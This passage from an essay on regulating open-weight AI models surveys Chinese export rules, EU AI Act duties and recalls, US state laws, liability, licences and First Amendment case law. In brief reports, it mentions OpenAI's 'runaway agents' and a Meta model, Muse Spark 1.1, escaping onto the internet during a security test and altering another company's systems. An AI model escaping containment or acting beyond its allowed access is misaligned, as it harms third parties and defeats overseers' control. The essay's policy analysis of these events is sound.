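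Other parts of the draft are meant more to keep valuable companies Chinese than to prevent misuse. Rong traces them partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal would not go ahead. The draft now lists a change of control to a foreign owner among the transactions that companies must register.

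### Registration and the draft's status

The revised list is still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the draft, and must state the recipient, country, purpose and approximate price. This also applies to exports that were already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect.

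A week later, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an English version in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and adds that the companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment. The Chinese text is closer to saying that they registered and then went ahead with open-sourcing and licensing. The English wording suggests that officials granted approval, but the announcement describes registration as supplying information and does not mention approval. The episode shows that two leading companies could complete registration quickly, but not that officials had judged their models safe to release.

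Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model, less than three weeks after the registration duty began, so the duty did not stop that release either. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The October announcement gave no date for the final list, and the ministries can still change the thresholds or the treatment of open releases.

Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with the American habit of sorting countries into friends and rivals, and presents China's rules as objective and non-discriminatory. The numerical thresholds do give companies a clearer idea of whether the rules affect them than an unexpected letter does. But the draft would also ease exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China supports, so it does not treat all countries alike.

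### What export controls can reach

Export controls work best on things that are hard to copy. Advanced chips are the clearest example, because only a few companies design and make them and each chip goes to a particular buyer. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls have nonetheless failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening. The controls did not preserve a large lead, but they may still have slowed the narrowing.

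Chip controls could slow the training of Chinese models but also make their release more likely, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights.

Data centres are the next best place to intervene, at least for models as large as Kimi K3. Even at one byte per weight, holding the model in memory would take 35 chips with 80 GB each, so most users depend on a company to host it. A government can require that company to check its customers or refuse certain work, but only where it has authority over the host. This approach does not work for smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b.

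Governments can control unpublished weights because few people hold them and the developer usually wants to keep them secret anyway. A licence rule is most useful when the developer's interests differ from the government's, for example when a company wants to install its best model in a foreign data centre or sell itself to a foreign buyer. The rule does little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it, so that task falls to the developer's security staff.

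The training methods are harder to control, because a deemed-export rule strict enough to stop engineers from taking them abroad would also stop a laboratory from employing many of its best people. Once weights are published, copies sit on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, so there is no single transfer to license. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

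The remaining point at which export controls could apply is just before publication. US rules currently allow publication, while China's draft rules would require developers to file a report and obtain a licence, which would be granted automatically. Stricter rules could stop a law-abiding company from releasing a dangerous model. But each government can apply them only to developers it has power over, so the world would be no safer if China held back a model and an American company published one of similar ability.

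### Countries that build on other people's models

Most countries train no leading models of their own, so their main question is whether they can rely on the countries that do. The June order showed that their governments and businesses could lose access to hosted American models overnight, through no fault of their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order led these countries to look for alternatives, and that open Chinese models were the most available.

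They point to several announcements made around that time. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and a day after that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order may well have prompted the slogans, but it can't have prompted the models, because training and preparing a large model takes longer than a day or two.

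Longer trends are better evidence that countries and companies were already moving to Chinese models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though, since they are probably more willing than most users to switch models. Most of this growth must also have had other causes, such as low prices.

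Building on downloaded weights protects a country from suddenly losing access to its model. If Beijing stopped all new releases, Singapore could keep running its current model but would not get the next version. Because AI advances quickly, the old model would soon be a poor choice for security work or programming, even if it remained good for translating forms.

How much a country would lose depends on who else is publishing open models. By Raschka's measure, a country cut off from new Chinese releases in December could switch to Amazon's Ergo and fall back by about four months, plus the time needed to adapt Ergo to its own languages and test it again. Mistral's models offer a European alternative. If China and the United States both restricted open releases, the loss would be much greater and would grow with every new closed model.

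A government that has a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and the United States controls the export of many of the best ones. A country could therefore depend on China for its model and on the United States for its hardware. It can reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of models from several countries, paying for enough domestic computing power to run them, and employing people who can fine-tune a replacement when a model is no longer supplied. These measures cost much less than training a leading model but more than subscribing to someone else's service, and their benefit may not show until that service becomes unavailable.

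## Testing duties, liability and licence terms

Export rules govern who abroad may receive a model. A government can also set conditions on release at home, by requiring developers to test a model first or making them pay for the harm it causes. Developers set their own conditions through licences. State laws in California and New York mainly require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets a regulator order a model off the market.

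### Which EU duties open models escape

The Act covers "general-purpose" models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these are roughly models that took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. A developer has duties under the Act if it offers such a model in the EU, whether for download or as a hosted service. Open models escape three of them:

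| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
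| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that open models help research and growth, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already makes it fairly transparent. But publishing them does not show what data the developer used for training or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering training data and copyright still apply.

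To qualify under the AI Act, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it free of charge. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, and so does a limit on user numbers like the one in Llama 2's licence. The developer may still check the identity of people who download the model. It may also forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety, as long as the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. The standard definition of open-source software allows no such limits, so a model can qualify under the Act without meeting that definition.

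The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American export rule. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

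At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 2.1 million GPU-hours OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b come to about 30% of the EU threshold. The model's Apache licence seems to meet the conditions for the exemption, so OpenAI can probably claim it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case because a model that matches Mythos 5 at hacking is an obvious candidate for designation, however little computing went into it.

People who modify a published model rarely take on these duties. The Commission generally treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold would be 700,000 GPU-hours, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves the safety duties almost entirely with the original developer, which has to anticipate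 what other people will do to its weights.

A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company takes on the duties. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU but let them use products that others had built on the model, so the exclusion may not have been clear enough.

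### What a recall could reach

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Christoph (2026) describes three increasingly severe powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents. It can then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a developer can instead offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

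A developer that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen also reports that when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

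The office has begun with its mildest power. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) expects the office to try informal talks before using its formal powers. Christoph considers the office badly short of staff and cites a recommendation that its team for general-purpose models grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

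The Act does not explain how a recall would work for weights that people have already downloaded. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines recall only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to" return them to their provider, take them out of service or disable them.

If the Commission ordered a recall of gpt-oss-120b, for example, OpenAI could delete the files from its own page. It could ask Hugging Face to remove other people's copies and altered versions, ask cloud companies to stop offering the model, and warn any business customers it knew about. It could not delete copies on private computers. It also could not demand that their owners stop using them, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. OpenAI might therefore comply fully with the order while thousands of copies remained in use.

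After such a recall, banks and hospitals would probably stop using the model, and new users would find it harder to obtain. But a criminal who already had the file would lose only future updates.

The Commission has less influence over developers with little business in Europe. In 2025 Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, thinks the law as written mostly covers dangerous open models. It wants the EU to impose duties on the sites that distribute the weights and give the AI Office the expertise to test models' hacking skills itself.

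### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California nearly enacted a law that would have forbidden some releases. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and test it before release. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

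Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and some academics argued that the bill would discourage open release. They objected mainly that it held the original developer responsible for altered copies too, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A company that published its weights might therefore have been held responsible for a version that someone else made for $100.

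The shutdown duty caused similar alarm, since developers cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded. Legislators later limited this duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers remained responsible for altered copies. Company lawyers might well have concluded that it was safest never to publish a model above the threshold.

The critics were right that the bill would have been harder on open models, partly because it would have required developers to consider what a model could do after someone had tampered with it. That requirement was reasonable, and it would have been manageable for a model that could do little harm even after tampering. The more serious difficulty was that developers had no agreed way to show they had taken "reasonable care", and a wrong guess could have been very expensive.

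Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved in it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and violations can cost up to $1 million each.

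SB 53 treats letting others copy or modify a model as a form of release, so publishing weights requires the same reports as opening a hosted service. But the law does not let the state stop a release. A company could publish a dangerous model as long as it honestly described its risk assessment and followed its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

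Both laws may still influence releases indirectly. If a company has published a promise to test its weights against tampering, skipping the test would be awkward and possibly illegal. The laws have much less effect on a company that never makes such a promise.

### From monitoring to a voluntary federal review

The federal government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for advice, which NTIA gave in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drawing on 332 public comments. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

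NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks became serious enough. It wanted the government to track, among other things, how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration then promoted American open models. Part of the monitoring continued, and in 2026 CAISI, which belongs to the same department as NTIA, measured the lag for several Chinese models. But the government never adopted a general rule for what result would lead it to restrict a release.

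By August 2026, the US administration was running a voluntary safety review of advanced models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government has said little about the review, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the gap partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban, but he thinks the campaign succeeded too well. He says the review is voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to take part might face export controls.

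Meta's plans show why the exclusion is odd. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review covers only closed models, the government would have examined Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta can withdraw, but not 1.2, which Meta can't withdraw once its weights are published.

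### Proposals for testing before release

MacCarthy wants Congress to require risk assessments for all highly capable models, open or closed, and to ban those that fail. Amodei's November 2026 essay also proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, but it would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training as well. Under its plan, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Unlike testing just before release, stepping in during training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, so there is nothing to leak. But the government would have to judge the model before anyone knows exactly what it can do.

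Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Public research bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would help set the thresholds. Most models would remain open to everyone. Developers would offer more dangerous models with clear scientific value only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical records, or let people work with them in an isolated environment without seeing the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

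The isolated environment looks much safer than approved downloads, because downloaded weights can leak, as the first LLaMA's did. Such a leak would effectively put a dangerous model in the most open tier.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading laboratories the safe harbour from antitrust law that they want, so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect them from lawsuits over misuse. The plan could give American businesses a steady alternative to Chinese models, but a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, who would need to be able to fail a model without the company losing its legal protection.

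Others would rather pay for safety than require it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only if their open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would give companies a reason to publish safer models, but it would not stop a company that ignores the offer from publishing unsafe ones.

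Any of these rules could hurt competition if it burdens open models more than closed ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models would favour closed models at home and hand leadership in open ones to other countries. This is a strong argument against banning open weights, but a weaker one against requiring a test for every model, open or closed, above a certain level of ability. Small developers would still find the test harder to afford, so the government could pay for it.

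### Enforcing a ban through hosts

A mandatory test needs some consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy would enforce a ban through the companies that store and run the models. Here are the main objections, with his replies:

| Objection | MacCarthy's reply |
|---|---|
| Published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. | People get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon and Google, which US law can reach. |
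| Criminals will ignore the ban. | Some people also ignore laws against guns and child abuse images, but those laws are still worth having. |
| Users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, so requiring them is pointless. | People can get round the safeguards of closed models too, and this is no reason to leave them out. |
| Foreign hosts and developers are beyond the reach of US law. | This is the real problem, and the answer is international cooperation, especially with China. |

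The first reply is fairly convincing for very large models such as Kimi K3, which most people use through a host. It is harder to stop a customer who rents empty servers and loads the model privately, unless the cloud company inspects what its customers run. Hosts can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but even slight fine-tuning or compression produces a different file. The reply is weak for smaller models like gpt-oss-120b, whose users need a host at most once, to download the file, and can get it from each other instead.

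Abuse images are a better comparison than guns because, like model weights, they are files that anyone can copy. Laws have kept them off most ordinary websites but have not eliminated them. A similar result would be worthwhile for a model that helps with scams, but much less reassuring for one that could help cause a pandemic, because it might take only one determined user.

In his reply about safeguards, MacCarthy understates the difference between open and closed models, since only the provider of a hosted model can notice an attack and respond. But his conclusion still holds because testers can remove the safeguards before testing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

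A ban would therefore work best before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. Enforcement through hosts is a useful backup, particularly in the first few hours afterwards and for the largest models. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give foreign developers a reason to have their models tested. Moonshot might agree to this if it wanted American customers, but a group that published a model anonymously would have no sales to lose.

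### Why liability is hard to apply

Testing rules specify what a developer must do before release, while liability makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. In theory, this gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Liability could also compensate victims, which none of the rules described so far would do.

How well liability deters harmful releases depends on how often victims can win. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from publishing a model that will do $1 billion of harm to other people. If the victims have a 5% chance of recovering their losses, the developer expects to pay $50 million and still expects to profit. It would hold back only if their chance were above 10%. If the developer is worth $200 million, it can't lose more than that, so the victims' chance would have to exceed 50%. Liability would deter a group of volunteers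 with no money even less.

The chance of tracing harm to a particular model is likely to be low for open weights. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers with a program that an AI model wrote, investigators usually can't tell from the program which model wrote it. The provider of a hosted model may have a record of the requests, but someone who runs a model at home can delete everything.

Even if the police find the model on a suspect's laptop, it may be a mixture of two published models that someone else fine-tuned and another person uploaded. The hospital would have to show that the original developer did something wrong and that this caused the attack. The developer could reply that the criminals chose to commit a crime, that someone else removed the safeguards, and that another free model would have worked equally well. The last point raises the problem of marginal risk again, and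 the hospital would have to prove its answer in court.

European law offers victims only limited help. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for them to prove fault. A separate directive on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It is debatable whether this exemption covers a company that gives away weights to sell chips or cloud services.

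Penalising a developer for skipping required tests or hiding the results would be more practical than holding it liable for crimes committed with its model, because regulators can check the company's own records without having to trace a particular crime to the model. The law could also hold companies responsible for the products they build on open models, since an injured customer can at least identify the seller. Neither rule would compensate a hospital attacked by criminals who had downloaded the weights themselves.

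### What a licence can enforce

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the model's licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, ban military use, weapons development and a long list of crimes. A licence takes very little effort to write, and it makes clear to honest companies what the developer will tolerate.

Normally only the developer can enforce these terms, because a victim of misuse is not a party to the licence and usually can't sue over a breach. Even the developer may have trouble enforcing them. A licence rests largely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since they are numbers that a computer produced through training. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

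There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it is anecdotal. In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as a sign that licences offer little practical protection once weights are public. Within days, Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Licence restrictions are a poor substitute for law because the developer can waive them at any time.

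We know about the Chinese case only because the researchers published a paper. Developers cannot see most private use, so a lack of known violations is weak evidence that there are few. Compliance is probably much better among large companies, which have lawyers, assets and products that outsiders can inspect. Terms that require credit are also easier to check. Llama 3's licence, for instance, requires any model built on it to have a name beginning with "Llama".

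Licences may be most useful against websites that host models. A developer can ask a website to remove a fine-tuned version that breaks the terms, and the breach gives the website a simple reason to agree. Meta made such requests after the first LLaMA leak, but they did not stop the model from spreading.

Many of the strongest open models have no restrictions on use to enforce. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. Someone who used it to attack a hospital would be committing a crime without breaching the licence.

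## Constitutional protection for code and weights in the United States

If the US government forbids a developer from publishing a model, the developer can ask a court to strike the rule down. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and since the 1990s several courts have treated computer code as speech. Courts have not yet settled whether model weights also count as speech.

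The First Amendment limits only the government, so Anthropic can keep its weights private and Hugging Face can refuse to host a model without violating it. The 2025 export rule largely avoided First Amendment problems by not restricting published weights, but a law that required developers to pass a test before publishing would raise them.

### Why courts distrust prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterward. US courts start from a "heavy presumption" that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

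When the government puts a newspaper on trial for a published article, people can read the article and judge whether the government is overreacting. If an official blocks the article before publication, hardly anyone can check the decision. Fletcher (1999) adds in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that people who need a licence may censor themselves. A scientist who depends on an agency's approval might leave out criticism of the agency, even if its officials would never have objected.

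Punishment after publication works badly for dangerous weights, because no court can get them back. A judge faced a similar problem in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article in which the journalist Howard Morland pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose nuclear weapon designs if they have reason to believe this will harm the United States or help a foreign country. The magazine replied that the information was already public.

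In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but reasoned that the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering its scientists away from dead ends. Only five countries had the bomb at the time. Warren thought that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

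Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers. Warren thought that case was different because those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied.

The order did not last the year. Physicists sent a senator a letter listing public sources that gave the secret away, and seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped its case after another newspaper printed a different letter that disclosed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. An appeals court cancelled the order, and Morland's article came out in November.

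The case gives the government only limited support. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, no appeals court endorsed this one, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. But Warren's reasoning fits some AI models fairly well. He thought a delay was valuable even if other countries would eventually get the bomb, and a few months' delay in releasing a model can similarly help people who are patching software. The case for restricting a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might even be stronger than the case for restricting the article, because the novice would not need a country's industrial capacity to use it.

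### Encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, along with a paper and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of this material. He sued in 1995. Under the rules in force when his case reached an appeals court, putting the code on the internet generally counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it, but anyone could export the same code printed on paper.

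In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West, ruled two to one for Bernstein. People can read source code, but a computer can't run it until another program translates it into machine instructions, called object code. Fletcher, who wrote the ruling, compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The court left open whether object code is speech.

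Since the source code was speech, the licence rule was a prior restraint, and the judges found three faults in it. Officials could refuse any export that they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that barely limited their power. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant who was refused a licence could not appeal to a court.

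This ruling has no legal force, though lawyers still cite it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court dismissed the appeal without a new decision. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but a judge held in 2003 that he lacked a sufficient personal stake to challenge them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

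Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't.

That ruling still stands, but it did not give Junger a right to post his code. The judges said courts should consider what code does as well as what it expresses. Because the export rules had changed, they sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

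### Software that unlocked DVDs

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios won a case to restrict code. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that both the source code and the object code were speech, because programmers could learn from them. It upheld the ban anyway, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it conveyed.

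*Corley* is probably the most useful of these cases for a government that wants to restrict weights. It suggests that a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a ban because of what the model can do. But the DVD program had one obvious function, whereas a language model does thousands of things, most of them harmless.

### The 2026 ruling on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

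On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously rejected that argument. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, points out that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but the First Amendment does not protect the kick. It also does not protect code that only performs a function. Publishers must show that the use they want to protect expresses something. Courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why.

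The judges did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained clearly enough what was in them and had turned down a chance to add the details. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). If the justices hear the case, their decision could also shape how lower courts treat weights.

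### Are weights like source code?

Arguments for protecting weights often begin with the choices developers make when they build a model. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points to Anthropic, whose staff write a "constitution" of values and train Claude to follow it. Özden compares this to a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as pure speech.

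People also learn from weights by studying them with software, even though nobody can read them like a page of code. Researchers found out how shallow a model's refusals can be this way. In *Junger*, code counted as speech even though only specialists could understand it, and in *Corley* even object code qualified.

One argument against constitutional protection for weights is that no person writes them. Salib (2024) stresses that AI systems learn their code instead of getting it from a programmer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in a 2024 Lawfare essay that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. A bank that downloads gpt-oss-120b to answer customers' questions never looks at the weights, and OpenAI is not telling the bank anything through them.

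The argument against protection seems stronger for most downloads. But a graduate student who publishes a small model so that others can check the claims in a paper is communicating with other researchers, much as Bernstein wanted to. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court could protect the student's release without protecting every commercial one. The case for protecting training code is stronger than the case for protecting weights, because people write and read code, and the case for protecting a paper that explains the method is stronger still. The First Amendment therefore gives the most protection to research methods, which are also the hardest for a developer to keep secret.

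Even if weights are not speech, the text a model produces might be. Barthold relies on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court used this right to strike down a law that made people ask the post office for communist mail from abroad. Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights in China, but an American who wanted to download one of its models could claim a right to receive it. Salib does not think AI outputs are protected speech, but accepts that courts should give some scrutiny to rules on tools people use to speak.

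### How the answer changes the test

Consider two possible laws. Law A bans publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Law B bans publishing a model only if tests show that it could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. No court has ruled on such a law, so the last two columns are predictions:

| The court's view | What the government must show | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|---|
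| Weights are tools, not speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Very likely survives | Very likely survives |
| Weights are speech, but the law targets what they do | An important aim, without restricting much more speech than necessary | Doubtful, since it also bans harmless models | Probably survives |
| Weights are speech, and the strictest test applies | A compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it | Probably fails | Uncertain |

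If the law worked through licences, the government would also have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint in the second and third cases.

Law B is better aimed at the danger, but that could make it harder to defend in court. Its test about viruses partly concerns the content of a model's answers, unlike a measure of training compute, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to laws that single out content. Critics of California's SB 1047 similarly objected that the bill would restrict models because of what they might output. One Lawfare essay calls the First Amendment case against the bill quite weak, because the state can regulate weights for what they do. Another argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would call for strict scrutiny.

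The government could still pass that test with strong enough evidence. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling aim, but the government would have a harder time showing that no milder measure would work, such as requiring developers to remove the dangerous knowledge before they publish.

In another 2026 case, a judge gave a lot of weight to harm. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, and in September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects that he also faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue. The ruling is only weak evidence of how courts would treat model weights, because it was preliminary and the dispute was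 not about publishing a model.

### Building speech protections into a licence

Lawyers have warned that rules on open models could violate the Constitution. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor such rules to satisfy the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

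*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This looks sensible, because a scheme with these protections would be more likely to survive if courts later decided that weights are speech. If courts decided the opposite, the protections would still shield developers from arbitrary decisions by officials.

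Earlier cases suggest what the protections might be. The faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules point to clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court also put the burden of going to court, and of proving the case there, on the censor. A licensing scheme for weights could combine these requirements:

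1. The developer gives an agency the model and its test results before publishing.
2. The agency has 30 days to compare the results with published limits. If it misses the deadline, the developer may publish.
3. To block the release, the agency must go to court and prove that the model exceeds a limit. It can present sensitive evidence in private.
4. The judge decides within another 30 days.

The developer would wait at most 60 days for a decision. That is a long time in AI, but much better than the open-ended wait Bernstein faced. The main weakness is the second step, because an agency slow to test a dangerous model could not undo the release. The agency would need enough staff to test every model on time, or the power to ask a judge for a short extension.

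*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the voluntary federal review of AI models a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by October. Secret criteria would be hard to defend in court if the review were required before publication.

### Different rules in other countries

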